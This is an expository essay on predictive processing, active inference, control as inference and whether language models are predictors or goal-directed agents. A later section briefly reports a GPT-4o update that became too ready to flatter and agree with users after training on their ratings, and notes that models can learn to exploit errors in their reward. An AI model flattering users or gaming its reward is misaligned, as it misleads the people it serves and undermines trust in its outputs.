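Michael Anderson and Tony Chemero argued in 2013 that the literature on predictive brains confuses two senses of "prediction". In one sense, one quantity predicts another if the two are correlated, as height predicts shoe size, and this doesn't require a model of anything. In the other, a system predicts its input by forming a hypothesis about the hidden causes of that input, which requires much knowledge about the world. Anderson and Chemero accepted that brains use correlations extensively, for example to compress sensory signals and to notice what is unusual. But they denied that this is evidence that brains infer hidden causes, and they thought that many of Clark's larger conclusions depended on such inference.

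An example is binocular rivalry. If an experimenter shows a face to one eye and a house to the other, people see the face for a while, then the house, then the face again, rather than a blend. Clark, drawing on work by Jakob Hohwy and colleagues, argued that this happens because people know a face and a house can't be in the same place. The brain therefore switches between two hypotheses, neither of which accounts for all of the input.

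Anderson and Chemero offered an explanation that doesn't depend on such knowledge. The signals from the two eyes are normally very similar, so each is a good guide to the other. When the right eye's signal fails to match the left's, the mismatch weakens the left eye's input and lets the right eye's through. Then the reverse happens. They pointed out that rivalry also occurs when each eye sees a plain grating at right angles to the other eye's. People have no general knowledge that such patterns can't coexist.

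Clark answers such doubts in the comments on his blog post *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing*. He says the theory requires the brain to compare its input with something, which has to come from a model the brain has learned. Without that model, he thinks, the theory would only describe signals looping through brain, body and world, and wouldn't explain why the arrangement works. He cites as evidence a 2010 brain-imaging study by Tobias Egner and colleagues, in which the visual cortex's response to faces fitted a sum of expectation and surprise better than it fitted simple feature detection. Paweł Gładziejewski, another defender, adds that the brain's models function like maps because they guide action, can run ahead of the input and let the brain find out that it was wrong.

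The imaging result supports the idea that the visual cortex compares faces with expectations, but a learned correlation could supply those expectations. Clark's point about models is stronger for behaviour that depends on something absent. A thirsty person who walks to the kitchen from another room is responding to a tap that isn't correlated with anything in view. On the representational reading of "goal", something inside the person has to stand for the water before the person reaches it, and the correlational sense of "prediction" doesn't provide that.

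### The dark room

If brains work to reduce surprise, we might expect people to shut themselves in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected happens. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a three-way conversation, in which the information theorist Chris Thornton presses the objection and Friston defends the theory.

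Friston replies that surprise depends on a creature's model of the world. The surprise of an observation is its log loss under that model. If a person's model gives total darkness at noon a probability of 1%, the surprise of finding it is 4.6 nats. For a cave beetle whose model gives it 99%, the surprise is 0.01 nats. It is therefore a mistake to equate surprise with how much the input varies, as the objection does. Input varies little in a dark room for every creature, but surprise depends on how far the input departs from what a particular creature expects. Friston adds that some animals are adapted to caves and stay in them.

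Thornton thinks this rescues the theory by letting it fit any behaviour. He imagines robots filming football matches. They all minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. A pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. A robot that assigns high probability to images made of blobs does nothing. Another assigns high probability to images in which neighbouring pixels differ, so it wanders off and eventually settles in front of a tartan flag. A third, whose probabilities reflect facts about football and elephants, identifies the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Thornton argues that if any behaviour can count as reducing surprise, the claim that creatures reduce surprise is true by definition.

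Friston accepts part of this. He says the tautology is deliberate and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. But he thinks evolution narrows the choice of models, because in any environment one model has the lowest average free energy. Clark doubts this, because many species survive in the same wood. By the end, Friston likens his principle to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't by itself give the course of a river.

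His reply solves the dark room problem by attributing the difference between the person and the beetle to their expectations. Both reduce surprise, but they head for opposite places because evolution gave them different models. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, which defends the same reply, gives aversions to low blood sugar and to dehydration as examples of innate "prior beliefs". Most people would call an aversion a preference. The agency argument's first premise, that an agent is a system that minimises prediction error, is therefore incomplete even as an account of animals, because it leaves out the expectations that determine what the animal tries to get.

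### Can predictions replace desires?

Some defenders of the theory think it removes the need for desires. Sander Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark write that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions" (quoted in Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020, *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*). On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry, and so expects itself to press. Defenders call the view the "desert landscape" because it leaves only one kind of mental state. Yon and colleagues reject it.

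In motor control, engineers often choose among possible movements using a cost function that penalises, for example, jerkiness. Clark explains that active inference replaces the cost function with an expectation that the arm will move smoothly, and the arm then does. The preference for smooth movement is still there, but it is written as a probability. Friston admits that there is "no free lunch" in this, because the calculation gets no easier. Turning costs into probabilities is also the basic step in control as inference.

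In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Colin Klein objects that a mismatch between prediction and sensory input doesn't determine which of the two should change. As Kiverstein and colleagues summarise it, a starving creature could eliminate its prediction error by no longer expecting to eat. It would soon die, but a creature whose basic drive is to reduce error seems always to have this option. They call this the Humean challenge, after the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act.

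Clark replied in *Beyond Desire?* (2019). According to a summary of the paper, he argues that evolution has fixed the predictions that keep people alive so firmly that the brain treats them as highly precise. Other motives come and go as the brain shifts precision from one prediction to another. He claims that this account is at least as good as theories that represent value and probability separately at explaining why some possibilities motivate people and others don't.

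Kiverstein and colleagues broadly agree, but note that survival can't explain why some people risk their lives for a thrill. They extend first priors to include habits and skills. Someone who drinks coffee every morning expects to be drinking it, so its absence is an error, which the person corrects by making some. In their account, feelings help to set the precision of these errors, since discomfort signals which ones matter to the body.

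Clark gives a simpler example in his comments on the blog post. When blood sugar is too low, the body has to fix the error by raising blood sugar, not by lowering the predicted level. Bodies do work this way, but then the error comes with an instruction about whether to change the blood sugar or the prediction, which is what direction of fit was supposed to capture. Defenders of the theory can describe desires as predictions with such an instruction attached, but they can't then claim that there is no essential difference between desires and predictions without one.

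In the same discussion the philosopher Markos Valaris asked why a bobsledder doesn't minimise error by predicting a crash and then crashing. Clark answered that people care about errors relative to particular predictions, not about minimising error as such, and that the bobsledder predicts she will avoid the crash and win. But a bobsledder who is realistic about her rivals may put her chance of winning at one in ten and still do all she can to win. Her forecast is one in ten, so the prediction of victory that guides her steering must be something other than her forecast.

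Yon and colleagues make a related objection about precision. Giving a prediction more weight means giving less to the evidence that could correct it, so a single prediction can't be both a goal that resists evidence and a belief that responds to it. In the temperature example, if the expectation of 37 °C gets nine times the weight of the evidence, a brain in a body at 36 °C estimates the temperature at 36.9 °C. The strong expectation that is supposed to make the body shiver also makes the brain's estimate worse. A thermostat avoids this by keeping the temperature set on the dial separate from the one on the thermometer.

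Their example is reaching for a mug. One state can't represent the hand as both at one's side and holding the mug. In active inference, the brain avoids this conflict by turning down the signals from the arm until the movement is complete. But experiments show that people correct a reach partway through if something disturbs it, so they must track where the hand is. *Active inference and speech motor control* discusses this objection and accepts that people monitor their actions as they carry them out.

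Yon and colleagues think some cases of addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder are difficult to explain without separate belief-like and desire-like states. Some people with an addiction expect a drug to give them no pleasure and still feel a strong compulsion to take it, and the mechanisms for expected pleasure and for compulsion can operate independently. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel driven to perform actions that they believe have no effect.

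They also suggest a repair using newer versions of the theory, called deep temporal models. In these, a creature has separate predictions about the state of the world and about the actions it might perform. A brain could then represent that the hand is at one's side now and will be on the mug in a second. This solves the problem of the mug, but not that of a person lost in the snow, who may forecast a body temperature of 35 °C in an hour while struggling to keep it at 37 °C. Both temperatures are for the same moment, so the brain can't tell them apart by time. It needs one number for what is likely and another for what it is trying to bring about.

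This counts against the claim that one kind of state is enough, but not against the idea that brains reduce errors, which Yon and colleagues accept. Clark was himself less confident in *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015), where he called the work on desire and motivation promising but wrote that the question was still unsettled.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

The idea that one state could be both a prediction and a goal is older than predictive processing, and philosophers of action have made a serious case for it.

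In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe contrasts "I am going to be sick", which is usually a prediction, with "I am going to take a walk", which usually expresses an intention. Both are about the speaker's future, and both can turn out false. Anscombe distinguishes them by the reasons behind them. A reason to think you will be sick is evidence, such as having eaten a suspect oyster. A reason to take a walk is something that makes the walk worth taking, such as a fine evening, and it needn't be evidence that you will go.

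The same words can also serve both purposes. In another of her examples, a doctor tells a patient, in front of a nurse, that the nurse will take the patient to the operating theatre. The statement informs the patient, expresses the doctor's decision and gives the nurse an order. If the nurse doesn't take the patient there, the patient was misinformed and the nurse has failed to carry out the order.

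If Klein's starving creature stopped expecting to eat, it would be like Anscombe's shopper coming home with margarine and crossing out "butter" on the list.

J. David Velleman went further in *Practical Reflection* (1989), arguing that an intention is a kind of belief. When you decide to take a walk, you come to believe that you will take one. People want to understand what they are doing, so they tend to do what they expect to do, and the belief helps make itself true. Before you decide, you could reasonably believe either that you will go out or that you will stay in, because each belief would prove correct if you adopted it.

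As with the two self-consistent forecasts for the bank, accuracy doesn't determine which belief to adopt. In Velleman's account, your other motives do, such as a wish for fresh air, and your wish to make sense of yourself leads you to act as you believe you will. His account therefore treats intentions as beliefs but still relies on desires.

A prediction can also be self-fulfilling without being an intention. An insomniac who is sure he won't sleep may lie awake because he believes it. Velleman can exclude this case because he requires the belief to be motivated by a desire for it to come true, and the insomniac has no such desire.

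An example from Donald Davidson is harder for Velleman to explain. A man presses hard on his pen, intending to make ten carbon copies at once, but he isn't at all confident that the tenth will be legible. He seems to intend to make ten copies without believing that he will. Velleman could say that making ten copies is only the man's goal and that he intends only to try, but then the theory covers less of what people ordinarily call intending.

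Still, Velleman's view is a problem for the no-goals argument even if it is true of only some intentions. If deciding to take a walk can consist in believing that you will take one, then a state can be both a prediction and a goal, and a system that only predicts could still have goals. The insomniac is a problem for the agency argument, because the prediction leads to a sleepless night that nobody has as a goal.

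### The steam engine that minimises prediction error

James Watt's steam engines used a centrifugal governor to keep their speed steady. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and raise the arms, which partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens again. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in the 1990s as an example of skilful control with no computation or internal representation.

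Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, show that one can nevertheless describe the governor as minimising prediction error. They treat the angle of the arms, ψ, as the governor's observation. They then write down a model for it, in which a hidden state x produces the observation and tends to return to a particular angle ψ₀:

ψ = x + z,

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w.

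Here x′ is the rate at which x changes, z and w are random noise, and α is how quickly x returns to ψ₀ in the model. Reducing the prediction error produces two rules, one for updating the estimate of x and one for acting on the valve.

If α is very large, the estimate goes straight to ψ₀ and stays there, whatever the arms are doing. The rule for action then becomes

rate of change of action = −c(ψ − ψ₀),

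where c is a positive constant. This pushes the arms back towards ψ₀ whenever they leave it, and with the right value of c it is the standard engineering equation for the engine near its steady speed. If α is small, the same model describes passive perception, in which the system estimates the causes of its input and does nothing about them. Changing one number turns a forecast into a set point, much as giving the expected 37 °C more or less weight decides how far the estimate follows the reading.

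This description has strange consequences. To get the right value of c, Baltieri and colleagues set the precision of the governor's observations to a constant divided by the moment of inertia of the engine's flywheel. The description therefore implies that fitting a heavier flywheel makes the governor less confident in what it observes. They also point out that one could instead treat the engine as the agent, acting to control its observations of the governor.

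Baltieri and colleagues don't think the governor contains any of this. They consider it a category mistake to look inside the governor for α or the noise terms, because these belong to the scientist's description, not to the governor itself. They compare this mistake to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before moving. They suggest that nearly any system can be described this way.

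The equations for prediction error are the same whether or not the governor has a goal. On the behavioural reading it might have one, since it keeps the engine near one speed when the load changes. Dennett's test probably excludes it, though, because we can explain everything it does in terms of balls and valves. On the representational reading, a goal would require a part that represents the target speed, and philosophers still argue about whether even the arm angle represents the actual speed.

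In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Baltieri and colleagues recommend similar caution about brains. To an observer, they argue, the governor *is* a model of its surroundings, while a brain may *have* a model that it uses. Having one might explain how people imagine things or think about what would have happened otherwise. The claim that a brain has a model is also testable, and it is justified if it leads to experimental predictions that nobody would have made without it.

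Clark makes a similar distinction using a wind-up toy car on his desk. When the car reaches the edge of the table, its front wheels drop over and a sideways wheel underneath touches the surface and turns it away. If staying on the table helped the car to survive, he says, it would count as minimising free energy, but he denies that it predicts anything, even though it reliably stays on the table. He reserves the word "prediction" for systems that compute errors and use them to learn a model. Rao and Ballard's network meets that standard, though it never does anything to the photographs.

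## Control as inference: choosing actions by conditioning on success

Engineers also turn costs into probabilities, without making any claim about brains. A route-planning program normally searches for actions that lead to the destination. In control as inference, the program instead takes a successful journey as given and computes which actions it probably included.

### Adding a variable for success

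*Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) treats actions as hidden variables to be inferred. Each action has a prior probability, and the program computes the posterior over actions by assuming that it reaches the goal within a set number of steps.

A goal of this kind is either reached or missed. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial on methods that several researchers had developed under different names, explains how to handle rewards of different sizes. The program's model of the world gets an extra variable, O, which equals 1 if a step went well. For an action a in situation s with reward r, the model sets

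P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)),

where exp(r) is another way of writing e^r. Rewards have to be zero or negative, since no probability can exceed 1, but subtracting the largest reward from all of them achieves this without changing the result. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action:

P(a | s, O = 1) = P(O = 1 | s, a) × P(a | s) / P(O = 1 | s).

Suppose a delivery robot can take the corridor, for a reward of 0, or the stairs, for a reward of −2, and the two are equally likely beforehand. The probability of success is e^0, or 1, for the corridor and e^−2, or 0.135, for the stairs. Conditioning on success gives the corridor a probability of 1/1.135, or 0.881, and the stairs 0.119. The robot's policy is to choose its route at random with these probabilities. If the stairs instead have a reward of −4, the probabilities become 0.982 for the corridor and 0.018 for the stairs.

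The robot's preference comes from the reward. If the designers swap the two rewards, the robot takes the stairs 88% of the time, although its calculation and its knowledge of the building are unchanged. Designers can also divide all the rewards by a number called the temperature. With the original rewards, halving the temperature is equivalent to doubling the penalty for the stairs, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability that the robot takes the corridor approaches 100%.

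Levine shows that the method maximises the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. This is why the robot sometimes takes the stairs even though it prefers the corridor. If it always took the corridor, its expected reward and entropy would both be 0. Taking the corridor 88% of the time gives an expected reward of −0.238 and an entropy of 0.365, for a total of 0.127, the highest total of any policy.

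For longer tasks, the program works backwards from the end. It computes the probability that everything goes well from each situation onwards, then weights each action by that probability.

### Inferring good luck

This calculation can go badly wrong when the results of an action are uncertain. Suppose the robot can use a slow lift, which always gives a reward of −1, or run across a busy road, which gives 0 or −10 with equal probability. The average reward for the road is −5, so the lift is much better. But the probability of success is e^−1, or 0.368, for the lift and ½(1 + e^−10), or 0.500, for the road. Conditioning on success therefore favors the road, with a probability of 0.576.

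Making the accident worse barely changes this. With a reward of −1,000 instead of −10, the road still has a probability of 0.576, because an accident already almost never counted as success and so contributed almost nothing to the total. Given that the robot crossed the road and succeeded, the probability that it had good luck is 0.99995. The program infers the luck along with the action, as though the robot could choose both.

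The figure of 0.576 is correct as an inference about the past. If a robot chose its route by tossing a coin, someone who later learned that the delivery had gone well should assign a probability of 0.576 to the robot having crossed the road. For a robot that hasn't set out yet, success is only an assumption, and making that assumption doesn't affect the traffic.

The standard correction keeps the world's dynamics, the real probabilities of what happens after each action, fixed. The program looks for the policy that, combined with those probabilities, comes closest in KL divergence to the distribution conditioned on success. In the example, this weights each action by e raised to its average reward, so the road has probability e^−5 / (e^−1 + e^−5), or 0.018. The stairs with a reward of −4 have the same probability, because the average rewards also differ by 4 in that case.

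The correction makes planning a special kind of inference. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers use "planning as inference" for several different calculations, such as finding the single most probable course of events. It shows that none of the usual ones is exactly equivalent to planning when actions have uncertain results, and that they are adequate only where chance plays a small part. The claim that planning is "just inference" is therefore true only of a kind of inference that is no use for forecasting. A forecaster who learns that the robot succeeded should revise the probability of heavy traffic, but a planner should not revise it just because success is the goal.

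### Wanting tea or expecting it

Active inference also computes actions from probabilities. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) puts the two methods into a common notation and finds that they differ mainly in where they encode preferences. Control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world and adds a separate variable for success, while active inference builds the preference into the model as a biased prior about what the agent will observe.

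Suppose a traveller at a drinks machine prefers tea to coffee, with rewards of 0 and −2. Under control as inference, the traveller's model contains which button gives which drink, and the rewards are separate from the model. An active inference model could instead give tea a prior probability of 0.881 and coffee 0.119. The surprise of finding tea is −ln 0.881, or 0.127, and the surprise of finding coffee is 2.127. These differ by 2, just as the rewards do, so the button that minimises surprise also maximises reward. An observer could accurately describe the choice by saying either that the traveller wants tea or that the traveller expects it.

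If the machine develops a fault and nine cups in ten contain coffee, whichever button the traveller presses, then in control as inference the model of the machine changes to 90% coffee and the reward for tea stays the same. The biased prior still gives coffee a probability of 0.119, which is far too low as a forecast but still accurately represents the traveller's preference.

Millidge and colleagues also constructed a variant of active inference that puts the bias in the probability of each observation given the state of the world, rather than in the prior. With a suitable choice of bias, this variant is mathematically the same as control as inference in a world the agent can observe completely. The standard versions don't always behave alike, however. Active inference includes a term for how much the agent expects to learn, so a traveller who doesn't know which button is which has a reason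 to read the labels. Control as inference explores only by choosing somewhat at random. (*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, a 2020 paper, proposes a modification for agents that still have to learn how their environment works.)

Some researchers in active inference keep preferences separate from forecasts. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) says that many simulations specify a separate distribution for preferred observations, though the theory doesn't require one, and that this distribution works much like a reward. *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) says that a model of states, observations and actions has no concept of a preference or goal at first, and that the agent starts to exert control once the model has "goal-directed" expectations. *Active Inference and Human-Computer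 Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) warns that "surprise" in this literature means something both unexpected and undesirable. A person is "surprised" in this sense to have a body temperature of 35 °C, even if they have been lost in the snow for hours and foresaw it.

A model with a separate preference distribution can represent both that forecast and the body's target of 37 °C. But this brings back the distinction between beliefs and desires that some defenders of the theory hoped to remove.

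Behaviour in a single setting may not show whether the reward or the prior over actions is responsible for it. Levine notes that any uneven prior over actions can be moved into the reward. A traveller who presses the left button 88% of the time may prefer the tea it dispenses, with a reward difference of 2, or may have a habit of pressing left, with a prior of 0.881 and no preference between the drinks. One way to find out is to swap the drinks and tell the traveller. Someone who wants tea will start pressing the right button, while someone with only the habit will keep pressing left and get coffee.

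### Language models as reweighted predictors

The same mathematics applies to chatbots that developers train by RLHF with a KL penalty. That training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the pretrained model, r(x) is the reward for a text x that π has written, E is the average over such texts, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model is

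π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(x) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states instead of a single text. In Bayesian terms, the pretrained model is the prior and exp(r/β) takes the place of the evidence.

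In the earlier quiz example, the pretrained model gave an answer 30% of the time and another question the other 70%. To raise the share of answers to 99%, the reward for an answer must exceed the reward for a question by 5.44β. If the penalty is ten times as strong and the rewards stay the same, the share rises only to 42%.

Without any penalty, the best policy is to produce the highest-scoring text every time, so a model trained to write jokes would always tell its best one. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's tastes perfectly. Other methods get comparable results by minimising a divergence from a target distribution, though they aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the usual method succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward,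 and they suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training.

Their account also covers methods that don't change the model's weights. Suppose the developers have the pretrained model write 1,000 continuations of quiz questions, of which 300 are answers and 700 are further questions. They keep all the answers and a random one in 230 of the further questions. About 303 texts remain, and 99% are answers, the same share as under the best policy. If the developers then train a fresh model on these texts by ordinary next-token prediction, it will also give answers 99% of the time. The fresh model has only learned to predict text, and the developers' preference affected it through their choice of which texts to keep.

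Korbak and colleagues use the word "evidence" very loosely when they apply it to the reward. Suppose a model completes a sentence about a new medicine with "works" or "doesn't work" equally often, and the people who rate its replies like good news. If the reward for "works" is higher by 2β, the best policy writes "works" 88% of the time, even though nobody has tested the medicine. A Bayesian forecaster would need an observation that is more likely if the medicine works to become this confident, but here the developers can double the weight of the "evidence" by halving β.

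Real chatbots fit the formula only roughly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that training approaches the Bayesian result as it converges, and that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain some experimental regularities, such as the average reward rising roughly with the square root of the divergence from the pretrained model. They also note that the reward has errors that a language model can learn to exploit.

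### Asking for a high score

Another way to get actions out of a predictor is to train it on records of past behaviour, each labelled with the total reward that followed (the return). The model learns to predict the next action from the situation and the return. To make it act well, the user specifies a high return and has it carry out whatever action it predicts. Decision Transformer is a well-known example.

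*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that such systems fail in the same way as the robot that runs across the road. One of its examples has a safe action that always pays 1 and two gambles. The records contain each action equally often. One of the gambles also pays 1 half the time, but its average return is −2.5. Among the records with a return of 1, two-thirds show the safe action and one-third show that gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions and gets an average of −0.17. More data won't help, because the model already predicts correctly how often each action appears in records with a return of 1.

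Their remedy is to label each record with the average return of similar behaviour, including when it turned out badly. They train a network to group the records by what the agent did, with as little information as possible about its luck. In their tests, this method earned the full 1.0 on the gambling task, where the ordinary return-conditioned model averaged −0.02 at best. It also did better at Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random (0.99 against 0.80) and at the puzzle game 2048 (0.81 against 0.57).

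A model can also mispredict its own future choices. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) describes a mountain race in which runners choose between a ridge and a forest trail. The ridge forks into one branch that leads to a certain win and another that leads into a chasm. The forest trail also forks, but both branches give a 75% chance of winning. If the runners in the records chose at random, half of those on the ridge won, and three-quarters of those in the forest did. A model conditioned on winning therefore takes the ridge only 40% of the time.

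That is too cautious. Once on the ridge, the model would condition on winning again and always take the safe branch, so it would be certain to win. But it makes its first choice as if its later choices will be as random as those in the records. This is the opposite of the error made by the robot at the roadside, which treats chance as if it were under its control.

Better prediction of the records doesn't correct this either, but Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining the model on its own actions makes it more consistent and increases its return. In the race, the share of runs that start along the ridge rises from 40% to 47% after one round of retraining and 54% after two, approaching 100% as the rounds continue. The model's behaviour improves because its outputs become its training data. Kulveit and colleagues had this kind of feedback in mind when they predicted that language models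 would become more agent-like.

### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

A system that acts on its predictions also has to interpret its own past actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this problem using two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not told where the prize is, learns that the chosen box always contains the prize.

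The expert knows where the prize is, so when the expert reaches for the left box, the model can correctly assign probability 1 to the prize being there. Now suppose the model has to choose a box without information about where the prize is, and it picks the left one at random. If it treats its own choice as evidence of the prize's location, as it would the expert's, it will assign probability 1 to finding the prize, though the real probability is one half.

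The solution is to treat one's own actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues write P(prize on the left | do(choose left)), using the same "do" that Bengio and colleagues use for publishing a forecast. The model's own choice reveals nothing about where the prize is, so this probability stays at one half. What happens after the action still counts as evidence in the usual way. (The motor system is thought to send the senses a copy of its commands for a similar purpose, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.)

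The mistake can grow over time. In a simulation by Ortega and colleagues, a model had five levers. The best lever gave a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert it was imitating knew the best lever and pulled it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Seeing the expert pull lever 3 therefore multiplies the odds that lever 3 is the best, relative to any other lever, by six. Seeing the pull go unrewarded divides those odds by three. If the model pulls lever 3 itself and counts the pull as expert evidence, each unrewarded pull still doubles the odds, so the model becomes more confident in lever 3 as it loses.

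Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. When the model treated its actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs and won only five times in one of those two. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more levers early and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of each run.

A language model faces the same difficulty when it reads text it has just written. Suppose it doesn't know when a village church was built and samples "1412" from a range of possible years. People who give an exact year have usually looked it up, so when a person writes "1412", it is a sign that they are well informed. A model that treats its own output as the same kind of sign will continue in the voice of someone who knows the church's history. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined fast-food chatbot that keeps saying cheeseburgers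 are on the menu, however often the customer corrects it.

They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation contains the information an expert would have had. They propose removing the effect in training by letting the model choose its own action and then showing it what the expert would have done in that situation. This requires an expert to be available during training. Recorded demonstrations generally aren't enough, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model's mistakes.

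Treating each choice as evidence is correct for someone watching the expert but a mistake for someone acting in the expert's place. Training a model only to predict other people's text does not reward it for learning this difference, because the model wrote none of that text.

### "Only inference" and "every predictor is a controller"

A system that makes nothing but inferences can still have a goal, so control as inference doesn't support the no-goals argument. The delivery robot in the corridor uses Bayes' rule to get from its assumptions to an action, and its goal is one of those assumptions. It has a variable that stands for success and picks actions according to how they affect the probability of success, which is enough for a goal even on the representational reading. Even if reinforcement learning amounts to Bayesian updating, then, a chatbot trained this way could still have goals.

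We also can't conclude that a chatbot has goals just because its training fits the formula for π*. The robot uses its reward whenever it acts, whereas developers usually use a chatbot's reward only during training. The formula specifies how often the best model gives each reply, but different mechanisms could produce the same frequencies. One network might represent what raters like and work towards it, while another might have only a large collection of habits, like the traveller who always presses the left button.

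Control as inference gives little support to the opposite version of the agency argument, that every predictor may really be a controller because inference can produce control. One problem is that a suitable reward is always available. For any policy π that never does anything the prior π₀ rules out, setting r = β ln(π/π₀) makes π the result of conditioning on success. For example, with an even prior and β set at 1, a language model that writes "mat" 60% of the time and "sofa" 40% of the time acts as if the reward for "sofa" were 0.41 lower than the reward for "mat". By that standard, a coin has a reward function too, with equal rewards for heads and tails. As with Watt's governor, we learn very little about the system from the fact that it can be described this way.

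Control also requires someone or something to act on the inference, as when the owner of Douglas's chess classifier plays the top-rated move. Acting on a correct inference can still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose a farmer asks a model when farmers with good harvests sowed their wheat, and then sows on that date. If farmers with the best soil tend to sow early, the model will correctly associate early sowing with good harvests, but a farmer with poor soil who follows its answer could lose the crop to frost.

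## Comparing language models with predictive brains

If brains also learn by predicting, calling a language model a predictor doesn't distinguish it from a person. Scott Alexander argues this in an Astral Codex Ten essay replying to readers who say that later training only adds layers to a machine that basically predicts tokens. He thinks they confuse levels. Evolution shaped the human brain and companies designed the models, but brains and models both learn most of what they know. A genome is too small to hold a native language or a mother's face, and nobody could write out by hand everything a chatbot needs to know. Brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input and correcting themselves, which Alexander calls a close but inexact analogue of next-token prediction.

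A system that learns by prediction may use processes that don't look like prediction, as a person does when working through a sum. Neither people nor models can report the mechanisms underneath. Anthropic researchers studied how Claude works out where to break a line of text, which is a next-token prediction task. They found that it represents quantities such as the number of characters so far in the line as positions on helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Alexander notes that the brain cells that track a person's location seem to use equally strange geometry.

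This is a good answer to people who dismiss AI thought. Anyone who says a chatbot can't really think because prediction shaped it has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to humans. Much of the argument would still hold even if the brain turned out not to learn by prediction, because Alexander, like Turner, also draws a comparison with evolution. His example is a monk who takes a vow of celibacy.

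Alexander's conclusion is about thought and understanding, and it leaves open whether models have goals. Two systems can learn in the same way even if only one of them has goals. For example, Rao and Ballard's network learned from prediction errors, as the visual cortex is thought to, but it had no goals concerning the photographs it was trained on.

### Outputs as actions

Kulveit and colleagues claim that language models not only learn in a similar way to brains but already are active inference agents, of an unusual kind. They compare pretraining to perception and a deployed model's outputs to action. Those outputs affect the world when people post them on web pages, carry out the plans in them or absorb their ideas, and when other software takes them as input. A model has no tangible body, but it interacts physically with the world, which they think is the kind of embodiment that matters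 here.

What the model mostly lacks is a path back. A person who moves a hand sees it move at once. A model's words may change what people write, but the model learns nothing from this unless the new text reaches the training of a later version. Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways this could happen, from the loosest loop to the tightest:

- Model outputs end up on the internet, and developers don't filter them out of the next corpus.
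- Developers use conversations with users to fine-tune later versions of the same model.
- The model learns continually, with its outputs and the users' replies updating its weights.

A loop is tighter if it runs faster, if each version keeps more of the previous version's weights, and if interactions make up more of the training data. Successive versions must also be similar enough for each to identify with the next.

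They predict that closing the loop would make models more aware of themselves and more inclined to change the world. They ask the reader to imagine receiving nothing but the feeds from dozens of security cameras. You could find yourself on the screens by knowing what you look like, but waving is also very effective. In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan suggested that you could also look for the desk with all the monitors on it. Kulveit agreed that a system could locate itself without acting, but thought this would be slower and less reliable.

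### Which loops exist now

The loosest loop exists, at least in part. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report that words ChatGPT uses unusually often became abruptly more common in spontaneous speech within two years of its release. Filtering out machine-written web pages would not remove this influence from later training data, because the people who picked up the words now use them too. Kulveit also mentioned in the 2024 interview that models from other companies often said they were ChatGPT, presumably because the internet contained so much text about it. This shows that text about models reaches later models, but it is poor evidence for growing self-awareness, since those models were wrong about which model they were.

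Developers have also trained models on users' reactions. In 2025 OpenAI said that an update to its model GPT-4o had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become too ready to flatter users and agree with them. The ratings rewarded the model for gaining users' approval rather than for reducing prediction error, so any tendency they strengthened was toward pleasing users.

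Every chatbot has a weaker form of continual learning built in. Filan pointed out that a model reads back each token it writes, which already looks like a closed loop. Kulveit agreed that the loop closes while the model is running, but compared it to a short-term memory that never gets stored, because the conversation doesn't change the weights. Longer conversations and saved notes extend this memory, but they don't change the weights either. He expected the loop to have a limited effect on agency, since a model's deepest abstractions come from pretraining, which has no such loop.

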